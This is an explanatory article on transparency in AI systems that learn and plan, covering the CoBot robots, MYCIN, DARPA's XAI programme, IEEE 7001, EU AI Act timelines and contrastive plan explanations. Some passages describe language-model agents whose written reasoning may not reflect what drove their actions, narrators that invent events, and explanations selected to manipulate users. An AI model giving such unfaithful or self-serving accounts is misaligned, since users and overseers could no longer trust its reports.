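# Transparency in AI systems that learn and plan: how users can understand them and decide when to trust them

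## Systems that learn and plan, and why their users need to understand them

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which a given person can find out what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Systems that both learn and plan pose an awkward problem, because one part may be easy to understand and another impossible. A system learns when some of its behaviour comes from data. For example, instead of writing a rule for recognising a closed door, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures of doors and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A system plans when it works out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal before it acts. Self-driving cars, game-playing programs, service robots and the language-model agents that book travel or write code all combine the two. The people who depend on these systems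 mostly see only the result and have to guess how the system reached it and what it will do next.

### A robot that makes deliveries

The CoBots are four robots on wheels that Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University built to carry objects and escort visitors around the university's buildings. Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, reported that they had driven more than 1,200 km. A CoBot has a basket but no hands, so when it needs the lift it stops and asks a person to press the button.

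The robot's planner chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It works from a description of the world called the planning model, which consists of the possible states, the actions with their conditions and effects, the costs, and the goal. For a trip from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh, one action is riding the lift. Its condition is that the robot is at the lift and somebody has pressed the button, its effect is that the robot is on the seventh floor, and its cost is the time the ride takes.

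In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso represent the robot's map as M = ⟨P, E⟩. P is a set of points (x, y, b, z), each a position on floor z of building b. Each edge ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩ in E connects points p₁ and p₂, where d is the distance between them and t is the time the robot takes to travel it. The route planner searches for a chain of edges from start to finish. If one chain takes 180 seconds and another takes 240, a planner that minimises time returns the first, and anyone who doubts the choice can check it by adding up the edge times.

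Engineers designed this planner by hand, along with the method a CoBot uses to estimate its position. The owner of such a robot can replace parts of it with trained ones in four common ways, which differ a good deal in what a person can still read.

### Four ways of joining learning and planning

The mildest change is to let learned perception feed the planner. A neural network (a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training) labels each door in the camera image open or closed, and the planner treats the labels as facts. The CoBots already share such facts. When one drives past a closed door where another is due to deliver, the scheduler tries to postpone that delivery. A person can still read the plan, the costs and the conditions. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote a program that describes the route by filling in sentence templates. Its account of the trip above begins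 "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues to the door of 7416. On another setting, it gives only a distance and a time for the whole seventh floor, 56.18 metres and 75 seconds. Newer narrators use a language model instead of templates. One of them, RONAR, from *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), enabled people to help a robot recover from failures more efficiently. But unlike a template, which can only mention what is in the route, a language model can also write fluent sentences about things that never happened.

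The plan does not show why the network labelled the door closed. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) needed separate techniques to find which regions of a picture had mattered to a learned image classifier before there was anything to put into words. If the door was in fact open, the planner will still produce a plan that makes sense given the wrong label, and an explanation of that plan will be accurate except about the door.

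Search guided by learned evaluations puts the trained part inside the planner. One robot can make fifteen deliveries in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, different orders. The CoBot team could compute the best schedule for their usual load of fewer than fifteen tasks, and for larger loads they wrote shortcuts by hand. A trained network can replace those shortcuts. It estimates, as a single number, how well a half-finished schedule will turn out, and the search concentrates on schedules with high estimates. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves in roughly this way. A person can read which options the search compared, what estimate each received and how many steps ahead the search went, but not why the network gave those estimates. The record is even less informative when a low estimate stops the search from ever examining an option, because that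 estimate is then the only recorded reason against it.

A third design has no separate planner. Instead, a learned policy, which is a rule acquired by training, maps each situation directly to an action. For example, it might convert camera and laser readings into wheel speeds. Engineers often train such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Because the policy stores no route, users cannot look up where the robot will turn next. Experiments on the network are needed to determine whether it forms something like a plan internally. Users can see the input, the chosen action and often the probabilities of the alternatives. They can also inspect the network's weights, but *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes an engineer's view that this "yields little explicit information"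 about why a network produced a given result.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues spent several years trying to explain agents of this kind for DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), they concluded that many agents with high scores were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. This is one team's judgment of the agents available at the time, but it is plausible that the two problems are connected. If a policy is a collection of habits that happen to work on the training cases, there may be no general reason for its actions that an explanation could give.

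The fourth arrangement is the language-model agent, a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools. For example, a user types "take this parcel to 7416 and warn Eric if it will be late". The model writes a short plan, calls a route-finding program, reads the result, and calls a messaging service. The text it writes along the way is its reasoning trace. This arrangement offers far more plain language than the others, and a complete log of tool calls is solid evidence of what the agent did. The reasoning trace is weaker evidence. A CoBot's wheels follow its plan, so deleting a step changes the trip. In an agent, the same network produces both the written reason and the tool call, and nothing in the design guarantees that the reason led to the call.

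Many products mix these designs. A language-model agent may call a conventional planner, and that planner may use a map with learned labels. Asking what users can inspect in each part makes more sense than asking whether the whole product is a black box.

### Transparency, trust and trustworthiness

Suppose two robots carry blood samples along the same hospital corridors. Robot A is transparent but unreliable. It has a hand-written planner and a screen that shows its route, how the planner scored that route, and its next turn, but its map predates a renovation, so a new wall blocks it on one trip in five. Robot B runs a learned policy and is reliable, having delivered 990 of its last 1,000 samples on time. It is also opaque, and nobody, including the manufacturer, can tell why it slows down outside the pharmacy.

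An explanation is information that a person receives in answer to a question about the system's behaviour. A person who wonders why A has stopped can see on its screen that the map has a corridor where the wall now stands. That explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the behaviour. The manufacturer of B could add a language model that generates the answer "because patients often cross here". This answer sounds right but is unfaithful if the real trigger is glare from the polished floor.

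In a 2016 talk, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich asked how to ensure that explanations are faithful (Dietterich, 2016). The possibilities he listed all involve interfering with the system: stopping it at an inference step, changing a feature or a parameter and watching the consequences, or letting users edit the explanation and checking whether the behaviour changes correctly. A first test for robot B would be to put a mat over the shiny floor and see whether its behaviour changes.

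Trust is a person's attitude that the system will do what they need in a risky situation. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. A nurse with no other courier relies on A while trusting it very little, and a colleague who trusts B may still carry an urgent sample upstairs herself. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it will do what people need in the situations where they need it. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right.

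On these figures B deserves more trust than A, but transparency can add to what testing shows. MIRI summarised the common view in 2013 that black-box testing provides some confidence and that a system open to inspection allows further checks. The thousand trips cover only the floors, hours and obstacles encountered on them, so they will be weak evidence about B after the next renovation. With A, an engineer can compare its map with the builders' drawings and see beforehand where A will get stuck. Engineers also need some idea of what the ten late samples had in common to know what to repair.

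Transparency also depends on scale and presentation. The same post asks whether a logical system that is easy to follow at 200 rules is still transparent at 100,000, and how much of any system's transparency comes from its interface. For example, a complete printout of the weights in B would be useless to the nurse.

### What a person has to know

Dietterich's talk lists what a human needs to understand to interact successfully with an AI system. The CoBots illustrate each item.

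- What the system knows and does not know. A CoBot's permanent map holds the walls. Chairs, tables and people are not on it, and the robot has to classify them as it meets them.
- What it can and cannot do. It can carry a parcel and cannot pick one up.
- The situations in which people can and cannot trust it. With their newer positioning method the robots drove 8.13 km on average between operator interventions. On the ninth floor of their home building the figure was 20.05 km, and on the fourth, which has a large atrium with movable furniture, it was 4.42 km.
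- How it will behave, including when it will start a clarifying dialogue. A CoBot asks for help when it is uncertain of its location or of which action to take.

The third item shows that an average can be of little use. Someone who knew only the 8.13 km average would supervise the robot too closely on the ninth floor and too loosely on the fourth.

Together these items make up a good mental model, which is what a person believes about how the system works and what it will do. People use it to predict the system's behavior. For example, people who share a corridor with a robot need to know whether it will stop for them. They also use it to decide when to step in. CoBots share information about blocked hallways and replan around them, but to a bystander, a robot taking a sensible detour looks the same as a lost one. An operator who cannot tell the difference will either interrupt good trips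 or let bad ones continue. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*, Weld, a computer scientist, suggests that when a system finds an especially clever plan that uses a rarely used action, it should perhaps check with a person first. The same article describes a more common situation, in which a doctor did not train the diagnostic system, cannot understand its learning, and gets no warning from it about its limits.

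Errors also need correcting, and for this the owner needs different information from the user. The visitor whose escort arrives late wants to know why, while the owner wants to know which part to fix (the map, the door classifier or the schedule) and whether to let the robot onto the fourth floor at all. Veloso collected questions of both kinds for her robots, including "Why are you late?" and "What is your internal state?" In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list similar questions for users of learned systems in general. These cover when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error, and they include the contrastive question, "why this and not that?"

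### Behaviour with no short description

All of this assumes that what a system has learned can be described compactly, but the first of the "fundamental issues" in Dietterich's talk is that some AI knowledge or behaviour may have no short description. He suggested that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, may produce a "hierarchical cross product of local generalizations". For example, a robot's policy might have a separate learned habit for every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as wet floor, trolley ahead or low battery. If the habits follow no common pattern, the shortest accurate description is a list of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. With thirty conditions, the list has more than a billion. Dietterich compared this to mathematics, where some theorems may have no short proof, only many interlocking steps.

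*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) makes this worry precise using the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The paper proves that any explanation with complexity below K(f) must get some outputs wrong, and that the simplest perfect explanation has complexity K(f). An explanation that reproduced every output would itself be a program for f, so it could not be shorter than K(f).

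*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) considers systems whose outputs are partly random. If such a system matches the true distribution of outputs exactly, the complexity of that distribution sets a lower bound on the length of any complete and faithful explanation. The paper treats this bound as naive. It applies only to an exact match and does not show how the length of an explanation relates to performance when the match is imperfect.

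The theorems should trouble a hospital that wants to understand its robot less than the word "impossibility" suggests. They concern explanations that are right about everything, and a nurse who asks why today's sample was late does not need one. They also don't establish how complex any particular system is, since a network with a billion weights may compute something quite simple, and no general procedure can calculate K(f). They do establish that when a behaviour is complex, every short account of it is wrong somewhere, so the people who rely on the account need to know where. Weld's practical advice, in the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017), was to use dialogue, since humans may never completely understand such systems but can keep asking follow-up questions.

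### How the question arose

People have wanted AI they can understand for nearly as long as the field has existed. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the idea to John McCarthy's 1958 proposals, and the abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, to a 2004 paper. Researchers made the first substantial attempts to build explainable AI with expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists. The classic example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections.

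MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was working on in LISP code. The group realised that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether an infection began in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts already established, and prints the rule that connects them. A second WHY moves up the chain of reasoning to the next goal, the organism's identity. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician asks how MYCIN established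 one of the three facts, it replies "You said so", because the physician had entered that fact earlier.

These explanations were faithful with almost no extra work, because the text was a translation of the rules that the program ran. They were still disappointing, because the rules did not contain the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its conditions, and the program did not treat questions as part of a dialogue. The group also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had been said earlier. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanation ranked as the most important requirement for such a system, but Dietterich recalled that buyers of expert systems in the 1980s demanded explanation facilities and then never used them.

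Learned models then overtook hand-written rules, which left no rule trace to translate as MYCIN had done. By 2016 several groups were working on the problem again. Veloso's interest came from the CoBots' success. According to Marquart's *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (2016), the robots navigated so well that they spent long periods out of sight, and the team began to wonder what they had been doing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, recommended $200,000 for her project. The institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems* summarizes the project, which concerns machines that combine sensing, computation and action, including autopilots, medical assistants and service robots. The project proposes to mine the machines' logs so that people can query them and make corrections.

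MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute devoted the first week of a colloquium series in Berkeley to transparency, and Dietterich gave his talk at that week's workshop on 28 and 29 May 2016. According to the programme in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, the topic matters because people find it harder to anticipate a system's behaviour and correct its errors when they cannot understand its internal states. The organisers wanted to see how transparent systems could be made without losing capability.

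DARPA funded a large research programme on the same question. Gunning (2016) presented it to prospective bidders that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The programme started in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. It defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Half of its agenda was autonomy, meaning learned decision policies for machines such as drones. Part of the motivation was a graph in which the most accurate methods were the least explainable. Gunning and Aha label that graph "notional", so it shows an expected pattern rather than measured results.

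After a four-year programme, Druce and colleagues reported that the people in their experiments formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them. They also advised that an explanation has to fit its scenario closely, which requires first establishing who is asking and what that person has to decide.

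## Deciding who needs to know what

A team that picks an explanation method before deciding who needs it has also picked whom to serve, often without noticing. For example, a hospital delivery robot might stop outside a lift with a blood sample in its drawer. The nurse who sent it has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to fetch the sample herself, while a technician watching twelve robots has to decide whether this one needs help. If the robot later hits a patient, an investigator will have weeks to work out what its sensors registered in the minute before the collision. A status light would help the nurse but not the investigator, who needs a log that the nurse would have no time to read.

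### Roles and decisions

Most people who need information about an AI system have one of six roles. The end user wants the system's result. The operator watches it run and can step in. The owner decides whether and where to use it, and the developer builds and repairs it. An investigator reconstructs what happened after an accident. A regulator decides whether anyone may sell or use the system. People outside these roles may need information too, such as visitors who share a corridor with a robot.

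One person can hold several roles. Someone who asks a language-model agent to book a flight is both its user and its only operator, so she needs to get the ticket and also have a chance to stop the payment.

In *Transparency*, Weller (2017) lists eight purposes that transparency can serve and distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. He considers six purposes broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful. These include helping developers debug, helping users predict the system or challenge a decision, and letting experts audit it after a crash. In the other two, the explanation is given to the user but benefits the company that released the system, because it keeps the user comfortable or leads her to buy something. A message such as "Almost there!" on the robot's screen may help the nurse plan, or it may only stop her from complaining.

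### Requirements that can fail a test

"The system shall be explainable" is a poor requirement because no test could show that a system had failed it. A better one names a person, a decision, the time available and how often the person must decide correctly. An example is "within ten seconds of seeing the screen, a nurse can correctly tell, in nine cases out of ten, whether a robot is waiting for the lift or stuck."

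This wording concerns what the nurse understands rather than what the screen displays. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguishes the machine's output, the user's processing of that output, and the user's resulting mental model. A designer directly controls only the output. The paper also cites research that found that fewer than 1% of studies of explainable AI included user interactions, so a method's publication record may be weak evidence that it helps anyone.

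To write such a requirement, a designer should first ask which facts would change the user's decision. If the nurse would do the same thing whatever the battery level, it can come off her screen. The designer should then ask when she needs each fact. The test has to include cases where the system is wrong, because a person who accepts everything will score perfectly on a system that makes no mistakes. The designer should also record what was left out and why, so that somebody can reopen the question when the robot gets a new job.

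### Three levels of information during a task

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to sort the information that an operator needs while a system is running. Their model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, comprehends it and projects what will happen next. It has a level of information for each:

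- Level 1 is the system's current action and goal. "Taking a sample to the laboratory. Waiting for lift B."
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints on its choice. "Lift A is out of service, and the route by the ramp takes nine minutes longer."
- Level 3 is the projected outcome, with its uncertainty. "Arrival between 14:10 and 14:25. One chance in five of missing the 14:20 collection."

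The levels can serve as a checklist for each role. Levels 1 and 3 give the nurse enough information to decide whether to fetch the sample. The technician also needs the robot's reason, which is at level 2. If she knows that lift A reopened this morning, she can see that the reason is out of date and send the robot there. The system's design matters most at level 2, because a learned policy has no route costs from which to report the nine minutes.

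The model is less useful to people who deal with the system before or after the task. An owner choosing which floors to open needs success rates over months, and an investigator needs a record of what the system did. If the system keeps learning in use, the operator also needs to know that its behaviour last week may be a poor guide to its behaviour this week.

### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers more of these people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as giving a stakeholder honest information that is relevant to the causes of some behaviour and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. The five stakeholder groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale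 from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For robots, the draft's levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
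| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users can be met separately, so a manufacturer may supply the simulation without the manual.

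A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A buyer therefore learns very little from the bare statement "complies with IEEE 7001", which Winfield and colleagues themselves call misleading, and should ask for the level reached for each group. Developers can also use the scales as a specification before they build a system. In Winfield and colleagues' example, a fictional company called nextVac plans a hospital cleaning robot and chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It stops at 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

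An assessor checks each level by asking whether the function is demonstrably present. This makes the standard practical, but presence is a weak test for the "why" function. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues wrote that levels 3 and 4 for users went beyond the state of the art in robotics. A manufacturer can now attach a language model to almost any robot and get fluent answers to the questions at both levels. The definition requires answers to be honest, but an assessor who only checks that the function responds cannot tell a faithful answer from an invented one. The working group also worried about explanations in general, because a system that interprets its own log can introduce errors that are not in the raw log.

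### A worked table for a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot with a hand-written route planner and two trained networks, one that labels doors open or closed and one that detects people. The table below combines the roles, the three levels and the IEEE scales. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital would have to set its own based on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

| Person and decision | Information | Test |
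|---|---|---|
| Nurse (end user): wait, or fetch the sample? | Current action, reason for any long stop, arrival time as a range | Twenty nurses each see ten recorded stops, half of which ended in a failed delivery. They catch 90% of the failures and leave 80% of the good trips alone. |
| Visitor (bystander): which side to pass on? | Next turn or stop, shown by lights or sound | Twenty visitors without instructions predict the next movement. Eighteen get it right. |
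| Technician (operator): which robot to help, and whether to override? | For each robot, all three of Chen's levels | In a simulated shift with three planted faults, including a wrongly labelled door, the technician finds each within two minutes and interrupts at most one healthy robot. |
| Facilities manager (owner): which floors and hours to allow? | Success rates by floor and hour, and a list of untested conditions | The manager gets records for six floors, one of them renovated since testing, and identifies the floor that lacks evidence. |
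| Engineer (developer): which part to repair? | Replayable sensor data, door labels, routes considered, software version | An engineer new to the project gets ten failures with known causes and names the faulty part in nine. |
| Investigator: what happened, and why? | IEEE level 4 log, plus the images behind each door label | After a staged collision, an outsider reconstructs the last minute from the log. The result matches a separate video. |
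| Regulator: may the manufacturer sell it? | Specification, test methods, origin and make-up of the training data | An independent laboratory repeats a sample of the manufacturer's tests from the documents alone and gets results within the stated margin. |

The nurse's test has two pass marks because a single mark for catching the robot's failures would be easy to cheat. A nurse could pass by fetching every sample personally, but then the hospital would get no benefit from the robot.

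The investigator's row is one level higher than nextVac's because this robot has trained parts. Even so, the hospital will get only some of the reasons it asks for. The log can record that the robot turned back because the network labelled a door closed, but not why the network chose that label. If the image is saved, an engineer can alter it later and see which changes affect the label.

Once the table is finished, the team can choose methods for each row. Some rows need no explanation technique. For example, a light that shows the next turn may be enough for the visitor, and the manager needs a well-kept spreadsheet.

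### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some transparency compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the developer who puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Three of its articles serve different people:

- Article 13 is for the deployer. As RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduces it, providers must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".
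- Article 14 is for the operator. In the 2024 text, it requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 is for the person on the receiving end. In RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the wording covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

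Article 86 covers only the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A rejected job applicant could use it to request an explanation of a decision based on a ranking system, but a patient whose blood sample was delivered late by a robot could not. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A hospital or bank could test this by checking whether people who received a wrong decision can find the error.

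The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

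The Omnibus neither amends nor postpones Article 86, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. It is less clear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the articles that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new rules begin. A deployer could cite either provision to refuse an explanation today.

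The delivery robot falls under different rules because the Omnibus moves machinery into a group of products to which Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component, or is itself the machine, where the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The network that detects people would probably count as a safety component, since its failure could injure someone, but software that only makes deliveries more efficient would not.

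All of this is separate from the duty in Article 50 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission says this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and its guidance includes AI agents as well as chatbots and avatars. A hospital's booking assistant can meet the duty with one sentence at the start of a conversation, but that sentence doesn't explain why the assistant offered a patient an appointment in March.

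### What developers of agents disclose

To fill in the table for a language-model agent, a buyer depends heavily on what the developer publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers. The owner and the regulator need information about safety, evaluations and effects on society, but the Index found that most developers share little of it.

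The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the companies that build the underlying models a score out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and added companies. But the wide gap between companies in the same year suggests that they are choosing to keep much of this information secret.

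Neither index measures whether a user can follow what an agent is doing while it works. A company could publish everything about its training data and still sell an agent that spends money without warning. Buyers will have to write the operator's and investigator's rows into the contract and run the tests themselves.

### When more information makes things worse

Weller argues that transparency can do harm even when the information is true, contrary to the assumption so far that the right information helps. Directing information to particular people addresses some of his cases much better than others.

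Giving each person only the information they need mostly works when the risk is that people will game the system. Weller discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts for US courts whether a prisoner will reoffend. A prisoner should be able to check and challenge his own score, but publishing every detail of the system would help people game it and would weaken the incentive to develop such systems. The prisoner can instead get the reasons for his score while an auditor gets the code and data, though the prisoner then has to trust the auditor.

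Targeting information to each user is also the obvious remedy for overload. Weller mentions overload only in a footnote, which says that a more faithful explanation may take its audience more time and effort to understand. Cutting the nurse's screen to three items helps her, but targeting does less for the technician when four robots stop at once and she needs everything about all of them. Only experiments with real users can show how much information is too much.

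Weller describes a road network in which accurate information slows everyone down. Six cars drive from s to t, three through u and three through v. The roads s–u and v–t each take 10x minutes, where x is the number of cars on that road, and the roads u–t and s–v each take x + 50. Every driver needs 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then all six learn of a road from u to v that takes x + 10. The first driver to switch from the route through u needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes. A driver on the route through v now needs 93 minutes and can cut that to 92 by switching too. After that, no driver can save time by changing routes, and all six need 92 minutes.

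Telling only a few drivers about the road saves them a lot of time and slows the others a little. Weller shows that with slightly different delays everyone gains, though the informed drivers gain far more. So targeting can work here, with some loss of fairness. A hospital whose robots share one scheduler can avoid the dilemma, because a scheduler that minimises total delay can have information about the shortcut and still leave it empty.

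False reassurance is harder to fix. Weller cites an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copier. With no reason given, 60% of people let them in. With "because I'm in a rush", 94% did, and with the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did. The empty reason stopped working when the researchers asked to make twenty copies instead of five, so a nurse with an urgent sample may be harder to reassure than a student in a queue. Still, "Stopped because of a delay" could reach the right person at the right time and only keep her waiting. The hospital can test for this by showing some nurses the real reason, some an empty one and some none. If the empty reason keeps as many nurses waiting beside a stuck robot as the real one does, the real one is not helping them decide whether to wait.

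A company can still manipulate people with explanations targeted to them, and good targeting may even make the manipulation more effective. Weller points out that a company can choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits its goals. A manufacturer might truthfully blame a late delivery on a crowded corridor and leave out that its planner ignores visiting hours. Requiring explanations to be faithful would not rule this out, so the hospital needs somebody other than the manufacturer to decide which causes an explanation must mention.

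Watching people too closely can also change what they do. Weller draws on work by the economist Andrea Prat to explain why US pension funds did worse in shares than mutual funds. Pension clients hear much more about their managers' strategies, which gives managers a reason to do what a competent manager is expected to do, even when their private information suggests a different choice. This is only a possible explanation, because the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways. Similarly, a technician might stop overriding the robots because each override appears in a weekly review. The hospital could review late samples instead, and open the record of individual actions only after an accident.

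Weller's last worry is that people will pursue transparency for its own sake. He asks whether we would prefer self-driving cars that we fully understand but that kill many people a year, or cars that we understand less but that kill fewer. The same question applies to each row of the table. If the visitor passes the robot safely without the light, the hospital should remove the light and spend the money on better brakes.

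## Explaining why the system chose its plan

A robot with a planner can give a technician reasons she can check, because a program can use the planning model to work out what would have happened if the robot had done something else. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, found that most research on explaining plans uses the planning model in this way. Explanations of the search algorithm mainly help the people who program it.

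### Six questions for a planner

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
3. Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan at this point?
6. Why do I not need to replan at this point?

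When a user asks "why did you do that?", "because it got me closer to the goal" is a useless answer, since it is true of almost any action in a plan. A better answer names the later action that this one makes possible. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand during the evening peak will be too high for the network to change its configuration. In a short plan, users can see such links without help, so they are usually asking a contrastive question, "why did you do that instead of something else?"

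The fourth question is easy to answer when one of an action's conditions is not met, because a program can name that condition. It is much harder to answer when no plan reaches the goal. A program may be able to prove this by searching every possibility, but such a proof rarely has a short version that a user could follow.

The last two questions come up while the system carries out its plan. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour. Its software keeps a list of the fixed facts the plan depends on, including that waypoint 32 connects to waypoint 36. At time 215 the vehicle detects that the two are not connected. The software can then explain that it must replan because the step at time 401 needs that connection. The same list helps with the sixth question, because a blocked passage cannot affect the route if it is not on the list.

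### Answering "why not?" by planning again

To answer a contrastive question, a program turns the user's alternative into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model, and runs the planner again. It then compares the new plan with the original on the measure the user cares about, such as time, energy or risk.

Fox and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard test problem with two rovers. In the original plan, Rover0 takes a rock sample at waypoint 0, and the mission lasts 53 time units. A user asks why Rover1 didn't take the sample. The experimenters delete Rover0's sampling action from the model and plan again, and the new mission lasts 63 units. So the first answer is that the user's alternative takes 10 units longer.

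In the new plan Rover1 does everything, and the user might ask why. The experimenters require at least one action by Rover0, and the planner adds a pointless drive. They then require Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, and the planner finds no plan. Rover1 does everything because Rover0 cannot reach the soil at waypoint 2 and only Rover1 carries the right camera. Replanning shows the consequences of an alternative, but these reasons come from inspecting the problem description. A good interface should therefore let the user look up both those consequences and the conditions that block an alternative.

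Choosing the constraint is harder than it looks. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) compares four ways of choosing it in a program called XAI-PLAN. In the paper's example, two drivers, two trucks and two packages start at A, and the packages must go to B and C. The planner sends one package in each truck, and the plan finishes at time 62. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so she replaces "load package 1 into truck 2" with "load package 1 into truck 1".

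The simplest method plans from the start and requires the plan to include the user's action somewhere. The planner then swaps the packages and still sends out both trucks. This satisfies the constraint but doesn't answer the question, because the user was thinking of a truck that already held the other package. A second method also requires the action to happen within a time window, which stops the planner from adding it after all the work is done, but in this example it produces the same useless swap.

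The third method keeps the original plan up to the user's action and plans only what follows. This gives the plan she wanted, which uses one truck and finishes at 104, so she can decide whether a spare truck is worth 42 time units. But the method also keeps earlier steps that are no longer needed. In a variant where one driver starts a long walk away, the plan still includes waiting for him and finishes at 186, although the other driver could do the job alone. The fourth method plans the later part first and then plans a new beginning that leads up to it. In the variant, this brings the finish back to 104. The result can still differ from what the user meant when she changes an early action, because the new beginning may no longer contain the situation she was looking at.

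The planner may also satisfy the constraint and then immediately reverse its effect, for example by unloading the package it just loaded. XAI-PLAN can prevent the planner from returning to the earlier state, but the new plan may still rejoin the old one a few steps later.

This kind of comparison is only as reliable as the planner. Planners for problems that involve times and quantities often cannot guarantee the best plan, so when the user's alternative does poorly, the planner may have missed a better version of it. The user's suggestion can also turn out to be better than the system's plan, which Borgo and colleagues count as a benefit of the method. In that case, the system should adopt the user's plan.

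### When the person has a different planning model

Replanning will not convince somebody who disagrees with the planning model. If the technician thinks a robot can safely drive with its arm extended, she has no reason to accept a comparison of plans based on a model in which it cannot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to correct differences between the user's model and the system's.

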